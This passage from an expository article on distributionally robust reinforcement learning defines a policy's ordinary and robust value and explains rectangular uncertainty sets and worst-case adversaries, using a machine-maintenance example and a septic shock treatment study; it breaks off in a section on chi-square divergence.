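# The Robust Value of a Policy When the Environment Shifts: Definition and Estimation in Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning

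## Markov decision processes, policy value and environment shift

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, where each decision brings an immediate reward and changes the situation for the next one. A policy is a rule for making these decisions. People usually learn or test a policy in one environment, such as a simulator or the records of one hospital, and then use it in another that may behave differently. Distributionally robust reinforcement learning accounts for this difference by scoring the policy on its worst expected return over a neighbourhood of environments around the one that produced the data. In *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2023) give this shift between training and deployment as their reason for the worst-case approach. The robust score modifies the ordinary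 value of a policy, so this section defines the ordinary value first.

### The ordinary value of a policy

Most of the theory models the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a transition kernel $P$. The kernel gives the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a treatment model, where a state can be a patient's health condition and an action the choice of medication. They scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, without loss of generality.

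The Markov assumption is that, given the current state and action, the probabilities of the next state do not depend on earlier history. Whether this holds depends on what the modeller includes in the state. For example, it may well fail if the state is a patient record that omits the source of an infection.

A policy could in principle use everything that has happened so far. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, starts from such history-dependent policies and then singles out the stationary ones, which look only at the current state and apply the same rule at every step. A stationary policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi(a \mid s)$. Once the policy is fixed, one can average the actions out, and what remains is a Markov chain that moves from state to state with probabilities

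$$P_\pi(s' \mid s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s,a),$$

and pays the average reward $r_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, r(s,a)$ in state $s$.

To turn an endless stream of rewards into one number, the model uses a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1. A reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times its face value. The value function of the policy is its expected discounted return from each starting state:

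$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_s\big[r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2\, r(s_2,a_2) + \cdots\big],$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and the subscript on the expectation means that the process starts in state $s$.

With rewards between 0 and 1, the value is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. This quantity, the effective horizon, indicates how far ahead rewards still matter. It is 10 for a discount factor of 0.9 and 100 for 0.99.

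Nobody has to sum the infinite series. The return from a state is the reward now plus the discounted return from wherever the process goes next, and taking expectations gives the Bellman equation for a fixed policy:

$$V^\pi(s) = r_\pi(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_\pi(s' \mid s)\, V^\pi(s').$$

There is one such equation for each state, and all are linear in the unknown values. In matrix form, the solution is $V^\pi = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} r_\pi$. This solution is unique because the right-hand side of the Bellman equation is a contraction. If two guesses at the value function differ by at most $d$ in every state, they differ by at most $\gamma d$ after the right-hand side is applied to both. Repeatedly applying it to any initial guess therefore converges to $V^\pi$, with the largest error across states multiplied by at most $\gamma$ each time. The harder problem of finding the best policy adds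 a maximum over actions to the equation, which makes it nonlinear.

### A machine that works or breaks

A small example will serve throughout. A machine is either working, which earns a reward of 1 per day, or broken, which earns 0. The discount factor is 0.9 and the policy is fixed, so only the chain matters. A working machine is still working the next day with probability 0.9. A broken one is back at work with probability 0.5. Writing $V_w$ and $V_b$ for the values from the working and the broken state, the Bellman equations are

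$$V_w = 1 + 0.9\,(0.9\,V_w + 0.1\,V_b), \qquad V_b = 0 + 0.9\,(0.5\,V_w + 0.5\,V_b).$$

The equation for the broken state simplifies to $0.55\,V_b = 0.45\,V_w$, so $V_b$ is $9/11$ of $V_w$. Putting this into the equation for the working state leaves $0.1164\,V_w = 1$, and hence

$$V_w = 8.59, \qquad V_b = 7.03.$$

A breakdown therefore lowers the value by 1.56. Of this, 1 is the reward lost today and 0.56 is the expected discounted loss on later days, since a broken machine is less likely than a working one to be working tomorrow. Because the reward is 1 in the working state and 0 in the broken state, 8.59 is also the expected discounted number of working days, out of a possible 10.

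### Evaluation from historical data

The calculation above took the transition probabilities as known. In practice an analyst has a list of recorded tuples $(s, a, r, s')$, each containing a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. The policy that chose those actions is the behaviour policy, and the kernel that produced the next states is the nominal kernel. A policy's nominal value is its expected discounted return under the nominal kernel. For the machine, this is 8.59 starting from the working state and 7.03 starting from the broken state.

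In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used such records to derive a rule for when to give vasopressin, a drug that raises blood pressure, to patients in septic shock who were already receiving norepinephrine. They divided each hospital stay into one-hour steps. The state contained vital signs, laboratory results and current organ support, and the action was to start vasopressin or not. The reward combined survival in hospital with changes in blood pressure, serum lactate, norepinephrine dose and an organ failure score, and the discount factor was 0.99. The behaviour policy was the one the clinicians had followed.

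The most direct way to evaluate a policy from such a list is the plug-in estimate. For each state and action, the analyst counts how often each next state followed and uses the observed frequencies $\hat P(s' \mid s,a)$ in place of the nominal kernel. The analyst then averages over actions using the probabilities of the policy under evaluation, not those of the behaviour policy, and solves the Bellman equation. This works because the probabilities of the next state, given the current state and action, don't depend on which policy chose the action.

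Importance sampling avoids estimating the kernel. The analyst keeps the returns that patients or machines really produced and reweights them. A recorded trajectory gets the weight

$$\prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi_b$ is the behaviour policy. Trajectories that the evaluated policy would have made more likely count for more. The full ratio of the two trajectory probabilities also contains a factor $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t)$ above and below the line at every step, and these factors cancel, on the assumption that both policies act in the same environment. Yang, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes*, list both approaches, together with a "doubly robust" method, as the main kinds of off-policy evaluation, the estimation of a policy's value from data that another policy may have generated.

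### Three gaps that are easy to confuse

An estimate from historical data can differ from a policy's value in deployment for three separate reasons: the evaluated policy may differ from the behaviour policy, the data are finite, and the deployment kernel (the kernel where the policy will be used) may differ from the nominal kernel. The literature does not distinguish these reasons clearly. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) found in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* that researchers use "distributional shift" for mismatches in trajectories, in the states a policy visits and in datasets, several of which can arise without any change in the environment.

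The evaluated policy may differ from the behaviour policy that produced the data. In the septic shock study, the rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of the 10,217 patients from outside hospitals, whereas clinicians started it in 31%. Among the 2,362 patients for whom the rule recommended the drug and clinicians gave it, clinicians started it in the same hour as the rule recommended in only 338. Such differences can leave the data with poor coverage, meaning that they contain too few of the states and actions that the evaluation needs. If clinicians almost never gave vasopressin early to patients in a certain condition, the data contain little evidence of what happens when they do, and importance sampling can give weight to only a few trajectories. If the behaviour policy never takes an action that the evaluated policy requires, collecting more data under the same behaviour policy does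 not help.

**Finite data.** Kalimouttou and colleagues also evaluated their rule on 628 patients held out at random from the same five California hospitals that supplied the training data. They estimated the rule's advantage over the clinicians at 15 units of the study's reward, with a 95% confidence interval from −48 to 129, so one could not tell from these patients alone whether the rule was better or worse than existing practice. The small number of patients can explain the wide interval, and the reweighting widens it further because it makes the estimate depend mainly on patients whose care resembled the rule. Since the training and test patients came from the same hospitals, the width is not due to a change of hospital.

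The gap between the nominal kernel and its estimate from finite data is sampling error, and its effect on the value is well understood. Chen and colleagues consider an analyst who can draw $N$ independent next states from every state under the evaluated policy, so that coverage is perfect. The plug-in estimate then comes within $\varepsilon$ of the nominal value in all states at once, with high probability, when $N$ exceeds a constant times

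$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2},$$

up to a logarithmic factor. Halving the error takes four times the data. Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 takes a thousand times the data for the same absolute error. The guarantee is better than it may look, because the total number of samples grows only in proportion to the number of states, while the transition table of the chain has as many entries as the square of that number. One can know the value of a policy well while knowing the kernel rather badly.

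A policy may be deployed in a different environment from the one that supplied its training data. Yang and colleagues describe a team that wants a treatment rule for hospital A but has data only from hospital B. If patients in the same recorded condition respond differently to the same treatment in the two hospitals, the deployment kernel differs from the nominal one. Even unlimited data from hospital B would not remove this intrinsic environment shift. The same kind of shift occurs when a robot controller trained in a simulator is used in the physical world. It can also occur when a policy is trained in a real environment. *A Finite Sample Complexity Bound for Distributionally Robust Q-learning* (2023) gives the example of a firm whose new market has a similar but not identical population.

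Two hospitals can differ without having different transition kernels. The septic shock rule came from five hospitals in California, and the outside test data came from 227 other hospitals in the United States. In-hospital mortality was 44% among the patients in the derivation data and 28% in one of the outside datasets. At the onset of shock, 19% of the derivation patients were on mechanical ventilation, compared with 57% in a Pittsburgh hospital system. If patients arrive sicker, that is a change in the initial states, in the terms of Wibowo and colleagues, and if clinicians treat differently, that is a different behaviour policy. The kernel shifts when the same state and action lead to different probabilities for the next state. This is quite possible here because the data did not include the source of infection or how soon doctors brought it under control. A hospital that controlled infections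 sooner would show better transitions from the same recorded state. Because the researchers had records from Pittsburgh, they could make Pittsburgh the nominal environment and evaluate the rule there, which is not possible for a hospital without usable records.

Coverage and environment shift can occur together. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2026) studies how to use old data to speed up learning in a new environment, and it treats coverage and shift as separate factors that jointly determine whether the old data are informative.

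### The same wrong number from each gap

The machine example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose the policy being evaluated is to service the machine every day. A working machine keeps working with probability 0.9 if it is serviced and 0.7 if it is not. A broken machine is repaired with probability 0.5 either way. A probability of 0.8 can then appear in place of 0.9 for three reasons.

Suppose an operator serviced the working machine on half of the days, and an analyst counts the transitions without separating them by action. The pooled frequency of staying in the working state then tends to 0.8, halfway between 0.9 and 0.7. Another analyst separates the records correctly but has only 20 transitions out of the working state under daily service, and four of them are breakdowns, so the estimate is also 0.8. Four or more breakdowns would occur by chance with a probability of about 13%.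 In a third case, the owner moves the machine to a dustier hall, where it keeps working with probability 0.8 even under daily service.

In every case the Bellman equations with 0.8 give 7.53 from working and 6.16 from broken. How a change in one probability becomes a change in value follows from an identity that Chen and colleagues use to analyse sampling error. For any two chains $P_\pi$ and $P'_\pi$ with the same rewards, and with values $V$ and $V'$,

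$$V' - V = \gamma\,(I - \gamma P'_\pi)^{-1}(P'_\pi - P_\pi)\,V.$$

The change moves 0.1 of probability from a state worth 8.59 to one worth 7.03, a loss of 0.156 for each day the machine is working, or 0.141 after discounting by one day. Under the changed chain, a machine that starts out working spends 7.53 discounted days in the working state. Multiplying 0.141 by 7.53 gives 1.06, the full drop in value from 8.59 to 7.53.

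The identity holds whatever made the chains differ, so it cannot be used to tell which gap is present, and the gaps need very different remedies. For the operator's records, the correct value is 8.59, and sorting the transitions by action recovers it. The correct value is also 8.59 for the analyst with 20 transitions, who needs more of them. If the repair probability is known, going from 20 to 2,000 transitions reduces the standard deviation of the estimated value from about 0.8 to about 0.08. In the dustier hall, the correct value is 7.53. More records from the old hall would only bring the estimate closer to 8.59, which is 1.06 too high for the machine's new location.

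## The robust value of a fixed policy

Before moving the machine to the dustier hall, the owner would like to know what it will be worth there, but no records from that hall exist. The owner may have a rough limit on how different the new hall can be, for example that no transition probability will change by more than 0.1. The robust value of a policy is the lowest expected discounted return that the policy could have under any transition kernel within that limit.

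Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the uncertainty set, the collection of kernels that the analyst wants to guard against, and let $V^{\pi,P}(s)$ be the ordinary value of policy $\pi$ from state $s$ under kernel $P$. The robust value is

$$V^\pi_{\mathrm{rob}}(s) = \inf_{P \in \mathcal{P}} V^{\pi,P}(s).$$

The set is usually a neighbourhood of the nominal kernel. In *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, Panaganti and Kalathil (2022) include every kernel whose next-state distributions lie within a given distance of the nominal ones. This distance, called the radius, may differ between states and actions.

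If the set is closed, it contains a worst-case kernel, meaning one that attains the infimum. Grand-Clément proves this by cutting the return off after $H$ steps. The truncated return is a polynomial in the transition probabilities, and with rewards between 0 and 1 the omitted part is at most $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$. The return therefore varies continuously with the kernel, and a continuous function attains its minimum on a closed and bounded set. Several kernels may attain the infimum, for instance when they differ only in states that the policy never reaches.

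### How it differs from neighbouring quantities

If the uncertainty set contains the nominal kernel, the robust value cannot be higher than the nominal value, and the two are equal when the radius is zero.

The optimal robust value is the highest robust value that any policy can reach, $\sup_\pi \inf_{P \in \mathcal{P}} V^{\pi,P}(s)$. With a total variation radius of 0.1, the robust value from the machine's working state is 7.19 if the owner services it every day and 5.61 if nobody services it. If these were the only two policies, the optimal robust value would be 7.19, but 5.61 would still be the correct robust value of never servicing the machine. The best policy under the nominal kernel can have a robust value far below the optimal one. Panaganti and Kalathil prove that its worst case can be as bad as that of a policy that acts at random.

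Worst-case regret compares the policy with the best policy for each kernel:

$$\sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \left( \max_{\pi'} V^{\pi',P}(s) - V^{\pi,P}(s) \right).$$

A policy can have a poor robust value and zero regret. Suppose the owner's only choice is whether to service a working machine. With a radius of 0.1, a serviced machine keeps working with probability at least 0.8, and a neglected one with probability at most 0.8. No kernel in the set makes neglect the better choice, so servicing has zero regret, even though its robust value is 1.41 below its nominal value. Regret is useful for choosing between policies, but an owner who wants to know how much income to count on needs the robust value.

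Risk measures address a different kind of uncertainty, the spread of the return under a single known kernel. The robust value does not penalize this spread. Conditional value at risk, one such measure, is the average return over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. Suppose the kernel is known and a policy returns 0 or 10 with equal probability. Its nominal and robust values are both 5, since the set contains only one kernel, but its average over the worst tenth of outcomes is 0.

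The two ideas are mathematically linked. Conditional value at risk at level $\lambda$ equals the lowest expected return achievable by reweighting the outcomes so that no outcome's probability rises by more than a factor of $1/\lambda$. Grand-Clément points out that this is a worst case over distributions of outcomes, where an outcome may be an entire history, and that it becomes a worst case over transition kernels only in particular settings.

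### Rectangular sets

So far nothing restricts which combinations of transition probabilities may occur together. Nearly all methods for computing a robust value need such a restriction, called rectangularity. A set is state-action rectangular if it is a product of separate sets, one for each state and action:

$$\mathcal{P} = \prod_{s,a} \mathcal{P}_{s,a}.$$

In a state-action rectangular set, any permitted next-state distribution for one state-action pair can occur together with any permitted distribution for another. A set is state rectangular if it is a product over states only, $\mathcal{P} = \prod_s \mathcal{P}_s$. Each element of $\mathcal{P}_s$ contains one next-state distribution for every action in state $s$, and these distributions may depend on each other. Every state-action rectangular set is also state rectangular. State rectangularity can be checked by combining any two kernels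 in the set, copying the transitions out of each state from either one. The combined kernel must always belong to the set.

The difference matters for policies that randomise. Suppose the owner tosses a coin each day to decide whether to service a working machine, and the machine keeps working with probability 0.8 on average. If the probabilities with and without service can each fall by 0.1, the average can fall to 0.7. A state-rectangular set could instead limit the sum of the two falls to 0.1, in which case the average can fall only to 0.75. If the owner always services the machine, both sets allow the probability to fall by 0.1, because the state-rectangular set allows the whole fall to apply to servicing.

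Grand-Clément traces the subject to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave, who used what are now called state-action rectangular sets and noticed that their problem closely resembled Shapley's 1953 stochastic games, in which two players jointly influence a random process. Two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui, gave the state-action rectangular model its modern form and provided algorithms for sets based on several distances. Panaganti and Kalathil, like many later researchers, date the whole framework to 2005. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem introduced the term "s-rectangular" for state rectangular sets in 2013.

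### The adversary's decision problem

Rectangularity turns the search for a worst-case kernel into an ordinary Markov decision process. The decision maker is an imaginary adversary who knows the policy $\pi$ and tries to minimize its return. Grand-Clément constructs the adversary's problem as follows.

- The states are those of the original problem.
- In state $s$, the adversary's action is a choice from $\mathcal{P}_s$, that is, one permitted next-state distribution for each action that the policy might take.
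- The adversary receives $-r_\pi(s)$, the policy's average reward with its sign reversed.
- The next state is $s'$ with probability $\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) P(s' \mid s,a)$, where $P$ is the adversary's choice.

If the adversary fixes one choice for each state, these choices form a full transition kernel $P$, which belongs to $\mathcal{P}$ by rectangularity. The adversary's value is then $-V^{\pi,P}(s)$, so an optimal adversary chooses a worst-case kernel. The adversary usually has infinitely many actions, but the standard theory still applies when the sets are closed, because the adversary's rewards and transition probabilities vary continuously with the choice.

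Writing the Bellman equation for the adversary and reversing the signs gives the robust Bellman equation for the policy:

$$V(s) = r_\pi(s) + \gamma \min_{P_s \in \mathcal{P}_s} \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} P_s(s' \mid a)\, V(s').$$

For a state-action rectangular set, the minimum moves inside the sum over actions, and each action gets its own worst-case distribution:

$$V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \left[ r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\, V(s') \right].$$

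The robust Bellman equation for a fixed policy is nonlinear, unlike the ordinary one, because the worst-case distribution depends on the values being solved for.

The equation still has exactly one solution because the operation on its right-hand side, $T$, is a contraction, as in the ordinary case. To see this, suppose that two guesses $V$ and $W$ differ by at most $d$ in every state, and evaluate the right-hand side for $V$ using the distributions that are worst for $W$. These may not be the worst for $V$, so the result is at least $(TV)(s)$. It exceeds $(TW)(s)$ by at most $\gamma d$, because averaging cannot enlarge a difference of $d$ and the discount then shrinks it. Hence $(TV)(s) \le (TW)(s) + \gamma d$, and swapping $V$ and $W$ gives the same bound in the other direction.

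The solution of the robust Bellman equation equals the robust value because it is a lower bound on the policy's value under every kernel in the set, and some kernel in the set attains that bound. Only the second claim uses rectangularity. For the first, one step of the ordinary Bellman equation under any kernel $P$ in the set gives at least as much as one step of $T$, which uses the worst distributions. Applying $T$ repeatedly to $V^{\pi,P}$ therefore produces values that never rise and that converge to the solution, so the solution is at most $V^{\pi,P}$. For the second, if the set is rectangular, the minimising choices for all the states form a kernel that belongs to it. The solution satisfies the ordinary Bellman equation under this kernel, so it is the policy's value under that kernel. This also proves that a single kernel is worst from every starting state.

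Value iteration computes the robust value by starting from any guess $V_0$ and repeating $V_{t+1} = TV_t$. After $t$ steps,

$$\max_s |V_t(s) - V^\pi_{\mathrm{rob}}(s)| \le \gamma^t \max_s |V_0(s) - V^\pi_{\mathrm{rob}}(s)|.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and an initial guess of zero, the error after $t$ steps is at most $\gamma^t/(1-\gamma)$. Iteration can stop when one more step would change no state's value by more than $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$, because the current values are then within $\varepsilon$ of the robust value. The distributions that attain the minimum in that step form an approximate worst-case kernel. The policy's value under this kernel is within $2\varepsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ of the robust value.

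Robust evaluation adds one minimisation of a linear function to ordinary evaluation for each state, or for each state and action, at every step. How easy this is depends on the distance that defines the set, and fast methods exist for the common distances. The set doesn't have to be convex, because a linear function has the same minimum over a set as over all mixtures of its elements. Adding the mixtures therefore leaves the robust value of a stationary policy unchanged.

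### The machine with a radius of 0.1

Under daily service, a working machine stays working with probability 0.9, and a broken one returns to work with probability 0.5. Let the uncertainty set contain every kernel whose next-state distribution in each state is within a total variation distance of 0.1 from the nominal one. Panaganti and Kalathil define this distance as half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. With only two possible next states, any probability that one loses goes to the other, so the distance is the size of the change in the probability of working tomorrow. That probability can be anywhere from 0.8 to 1 for a working machine and from 0.4 to 0.6 for a broken one.

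Value iteration from a guess of zero first gives 1 for the working state and 0 for the broken one. Since working is worth more, the adversary makes it as unlikely as possible, choosing 0.8 and 0.4. The next step gives

$$1 + 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 1 = 1.72 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.9 \times 0.4 \times 1 = 0.36,$$

and the one after that gives 2.30 and 0.81. Working remains the better state throughout, so the adversary never changes its choices. The error bound guarantees an accuracy of 0.01 after 63 steps.

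Here one can also solve the equations directly, because the worst-case kernel is already clear. Let $\rho$ be the radius, at most 0.5 so that both probabilities stay at or above zero. The robust Bellman equations are

$$V_w = 1 + 0.9\,[V_b + (0.9-\rho)(V_w - V_b)],$$
$$V_b = 0.9\,[V_b + (0.5-\rho)(V_w - V_b)].$$

Subtracting one from the other removes the radius, since it lowers both probabilities equally:

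$$V_w - V_b = 1 + 0.9 \times 0.4\,(V_w - V_b), \qquad V_w - V_b = \frac{1}{0.64} = 1.5625.$$

A breakdown costs 1.5625 whatever the radius. The equation for the broken state then gives $V_b = 9\,(0.5-\rho) \times 1.5625$, and adding the cost of a breakdown gives the value from working:

$$V_w = 8.59375 - 14.0625\,\rho, \qquad V_b = 7.03125 - 14.0625\,\rho.$$

For a radius of 0.1, the robust value is 7.19 from working and 5.63 from broken.

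The slope follows from the same calculation as the loss in the dustier hall. The adversary's shift lowers the value by $0.9 \times 1.5625\,\rho = 1.40625\,\rho$ a day, but now on every day of an effective horizon of 10 days, not only on the days when the machine is working.

At a radius of 0.5, a broken machine is never repaired, and the robust value is 1.56 from working and 0 from broken. A larger radius cannot lower the value from broken any further, so the value from working falls more slowly, as $1/(0.19 + 0.9\rho)$, until it reaches 1 at a radius of 0.9. At that radius, a working machine breaks after its first day and stays broken.

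### Adversaries and policies that use history

The robust value is defined with one kernel in force for the whole future. For a stationary policy and a rectangular set, an adversary who could change the kernel every day, even in response to what had happened so far, could do no more harm than one who picks the worst-case kernel and keeps it. The policy reacts only to the current state, so the adversary faces an ordinary Markov decision process, where the past does not affect future rewards or the available choices once the current state is known. Such a process always has a best policy that makes the same choice whenever it is in the same state, which for the adversary means keeping one kernel. The machine's robust value of 7.19 is therefore also a guarantee for a hall whose conditions vary daily, as long as they stay within the radius.

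This equivalence fails if the policy uses history, because past transitions can reveal which kernel is in effect. Grand-Clément gives an example with a start state and two actions. One action leads to a good state, with reward 1, and the other to a bad state, with reward 0. The process then returns to the start state. The uncertainty set contains two kernels, which differ only in which action leads to the good state.

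With a discount factor of 0.9, the best worst-case value of a stationary policy is 2.37, which it gets by tossing a coin each time. A learning policy tosses a coin once, observes where the action leads, and then always takes the action that this result indicates will lead to the good state. If one kernel stays in force, this policy is worth 4.29, whichever of the two kernels it is. If the adversary can switch kernels after seeing the history, it can predict every move after the first, so the learning policy earns nothing more and is worth 0.45, while the coin-tossing policy is still worth 2.37. So someone evaluating a learning policy has to decide whether the deployment environment is fixed or can change. Whether the set of kernels is convex also matters for learning policies, though not for stationary ones. If the set includes all mixtures of the two kernels, the learning policy's worst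 case under a fixed kernel drops from 4.29 to 2.37, since an even mixture leaves nothing to learn.

Wang and colleagues examined whether a robust Bellman equation gives the optimal robust value in 36 cases, which differ in what the policy and the adversary may remember, whether the policy may randomise, and the shape of the uncertainty set. They trace the equation's failures to the policy's ability to learn about the adversary. The equation holds under every combination of memory for state-action rectangular sets, and also for convex state rectangular sets if the policy may randomise.

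They also explain when each kind of adversary is appropriate in practice. A fixed kernel is appropriate if the deployment environment is a Markov decision process with the same states but different transition probabilities. An adversary with memory is more appropriate if hidden variables affect the transitions, because the environment then appears to depend on its own past. The septic shock records left out the source of infection, so a hospital described by those records could well appear to depend on its past.

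### What fails without rectangularity

Suppose the machine's maintenance crew can shift some of its hours from prevention to repair. Let $x$, between 0 and 0.1, measure the shift. A working machine keeps working with probability $0.9 - x$, and a broken one returns to work with probability $0.5 + 4x$. The possible kernels form a convex set with a single unknown, $x$, but the set is not rectangular, because the same $x$ appears in both states.

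If the machine starts out working, the worst kernel has $x = 0.1$ and a value of 8.35. If it starts out broken, the worst kernel has $x = 0$ and a value of 7.03. No single kernel is worst from both states, but the robust Bellman equation minimises in each state separately. It combines a probability of 0.8 for the working machine with 0.5 for the broken one, which no crew schedule in the set produces. The resulting values, 7.53 and 6.16, are both lower than the true robust values.

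These lower numbers would be correct for a crew that could change its hours every morning after seeing the state of the machine. Grand-Clément proves this in general for stationary policies. If the adversary can choose again at each step after seeing the state, any closed set gives the same worst-case return as the smallest state rectangular set that contains it. If the adversary also sees the action before choosing, the same holds for the smallest state-action rectangular set.

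Even an adversary who must choose before seeing the current state can gain from changing the kernel when the set is not rectangular. Another of Grand-Clément's examples has two states, and the reward is 1 whenever the process stays in the same state. The set contains a kernel that always sends the process to the first state, a kernel that always sends it to the second, and all mixtures of the two. An adversary who alternates between the two pure kernels makes the process change state at every step, so the return is 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the return under the worst fixed mixture is 4.99.

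Finding the fixed worst-case kernel in a non-rectangular set is NP-hard in general, which means that an efficient method for it would also solve a large class of problems that computer scientists widely regard as intractable. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Goh and coauthors that uses one of these, the Hamiltonian cycle problem. This problem is to decide whether one can travel along the arrows of a network, visit each of its $n$ points exactly once, and return to the start.

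This becomes a policy evaluation when each point is a state with only one action. The reward is 1 in the start state and 0 in all others. The uncertainty set contains every kernel that moves only along the arrows and whose transition probabilities into each state sum to 1. The condition on the sums links the transition probabilities of different states, so the set is not rectangular. It is still convex, and a short list of linear constraints describes it.

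The adversary wants to keep the process away from the start state for as long as possible. Let $\tau$ be the random number of steps between one visit to the start and the next. Each visit pays 1, discounted by $\gamma^\tau$ relative to the visit before it, so the expected return is

$$\frac{1}{1 - \mathbb{E}[\gamma^\tau]} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{1 - \gamma^{\mathbb{E}[\tau]}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma^n}.$$

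The first inequality is Jensen's. Because $\gamma^\tau$ is a convex function of the return time $\tau$, its average is at least its value at the average return time. The second holds because the condition on entering probabilities makes the process spend equal long-run shares of time in all the states that it keeps revisiting from the start. There are at most $n$ of these states, so the average return time is at most $n$.

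If the network has a Hamiltonian cycle, the adversary can follow it. The process then comes back to the start state after exactly $n$ steps every time, and the return equals the lower bound. Conversely, if some kernel reaches the bound, both inequalities must be equalities, so the process always takes exactly $n$ steps to come back. By Birkhoff's theorem, every kernel in this set is a mixture of deterministic kernels that also use only the arrows and give each state exactly one successor and one predecessor. Each deterministic kernel has a loop through the start state. If one of these loops were shorter than $n$, the mixture would sometimes come back early, which it never does. Each loop therefore passes through all $n$ states and is a Hamiltonian cycle.

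Deciding whether the robust value is at most $1/(1-\gamma^n)$ therefore also decides whether the cycle exists. For four states and a discount factor of 0.9, this threshold is 2.91. The problem is hard only because the constraint couples the states, since the policy is fixed and each individual kernel is easy to evaluate.

This result concerns the hardest cases, and some non-rectangular sets are manageable. The crew example, for instance, needs only a search over a single number. But Grand-Clément also shows that rectangularity is close to necessary for the Bellman approach. The robust Bellman equation gives the correct optimal robust value for every reward function, discount factor and starting distribution only if the set is state rectangular once all mixtures of its members are added.

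### The price of rectangularity

Rectangularity makes the computation easier but less realistic, because the worst case can change every state's transition probabilities independently and by the full radius. In the machine example, a radius of 0.1 lowers both the probability of staying in work and the probability of repair. If the owner knows that dust wears out moving parts but does not slow down repairs, the worst-case value from the working state is 7.53, which the rectangular calculation understates by 0.35. The worst-case value is also 7.53 if the owner believes that the changes in the two states add up to at most 0.1, because the worst way to divide that total is to apply all of it to the working state.

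The problem tends to be greater in larger models. A hospital that is slower to control infections may have worse transitions from many recorded conditions, but these changes share a cause that may leave other conditions unaffected. A rectangular set ignores this link. It includes a kernel in which the transitions from every condition worsen as much as that condition's radius allows, each in the direction that hurts the policy most, and there may be no real hospital like that. Wang and colleagues warn that too strong an adversary leads to overly cautious policies that prepare for unrealistic scenarios. Several methods reduce this conservatism, for instance by limiting how many times the adversary may depart from the nominal kernel.

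Replacing a set of plausible kernels with a larger rectangular one can lower the robust value but never raise it, so any error is an underestimate. If the deployment kernel belongs to the original set, the policy will earn at least the computed amount on average. The owner who relies on 7.19 for a hall where the true value is 7.53 will not be disappointed, but might turn down a worthwhile move.

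## How distance between transition distributions is measured

The machine's robust value of 7.19 depends on both the radius of 0.1 and the choice of distance. Total variation is one of five commonly used distances, and each lets the adversary change the transition probabilities in different ways.

For a fixed state and action, let $p$ be the nominal distribution of the next state, $q$ an alternative distribution, and $v(s')$ the value of next state $s'$. The robust Bellman equation uses the worst-case expectation, which is the smallest $\sum q(s')v(s')$ over all $q$ within distance $\rho$ of $p$. Minimising directly over $q$ involves as many unknowns as there are states. The dual form instead maximises over a single number and consists almost entirely of expectations under $p$, which can be estimated from historical data.

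Total variation, chi-square and Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence belong to one family, the $\phi$-divergences. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) defines them through a convex function $\phi$ with $\phi(1)=0$, which puts a cost on the ratio of new to old probability. For a finite number of states and positive $p(s')$,

$$D_\phi(q,p) = \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\phi\!\left(\frac{q(s')}{p(s')}\right).$$

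The function is $\tfrac12|t-1|$ for total variation, $(t-1)^2$ for chi-square and $t\ln t - t + 1$ for KL. Density-ratio bounds instead limit the ratio itself, and Wasserstein distance measures how far probability mass has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

### Total variation

Within a total variation radius of $\rho$, the worst case takes probability $\rho$ away from the most valuable next states, starting from the top, and puts it all on the least valuable state. The dual form is

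$$\min_q \sum_{s'} q(s')v(s') = \max_{\tau}\left\{\sum_{s'} p(s')\min(v(s'),\tau) - \rho\,(\tau - v_{\min})\right\},$$

where $v_{\min}$ is the lowest value of any state and $\tau$ ranges from $v_{\min}$ to the highest value.

Capping all values at some $\tau$ cannot raise the expectation under $q$. The capped values span a range of $\tau - v_{\min}$, so moving probability $\rho$ lowers their expectation by at most $\rho(\tau - v_{\min})$. The right-hand side is therefore a lower bound for every $\tau$. The bound is exact when $\tau$ is the value at which the adversary runs out of probability to move.

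For the working machine, the best cap is its own value, 7.19. The formula gives a worst-case expectation of $7.03 - 0.1 \times 1.56 = 6.875$, and $1 + 0.9 \times 6.875$ is again 7.19. Only the term $v_{\min}$ is not an expectation under $p$. It is the lowest value among all states in the model, including those that never follow the current one.

### Chi-square divergence

In *Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Panaganti and Kalathil (2023) define the chi-square distance as

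$$\chi^2(q,p) = \sum_{s'} \frac{(q(s')-p(s'))^2}{p(s')}.$$

Let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of $v$ under $p$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no $q$ within radius $\rho$ can lower the expectation by more than $\sqrt{\rho}\,\sigma$. Reaching that limit requires

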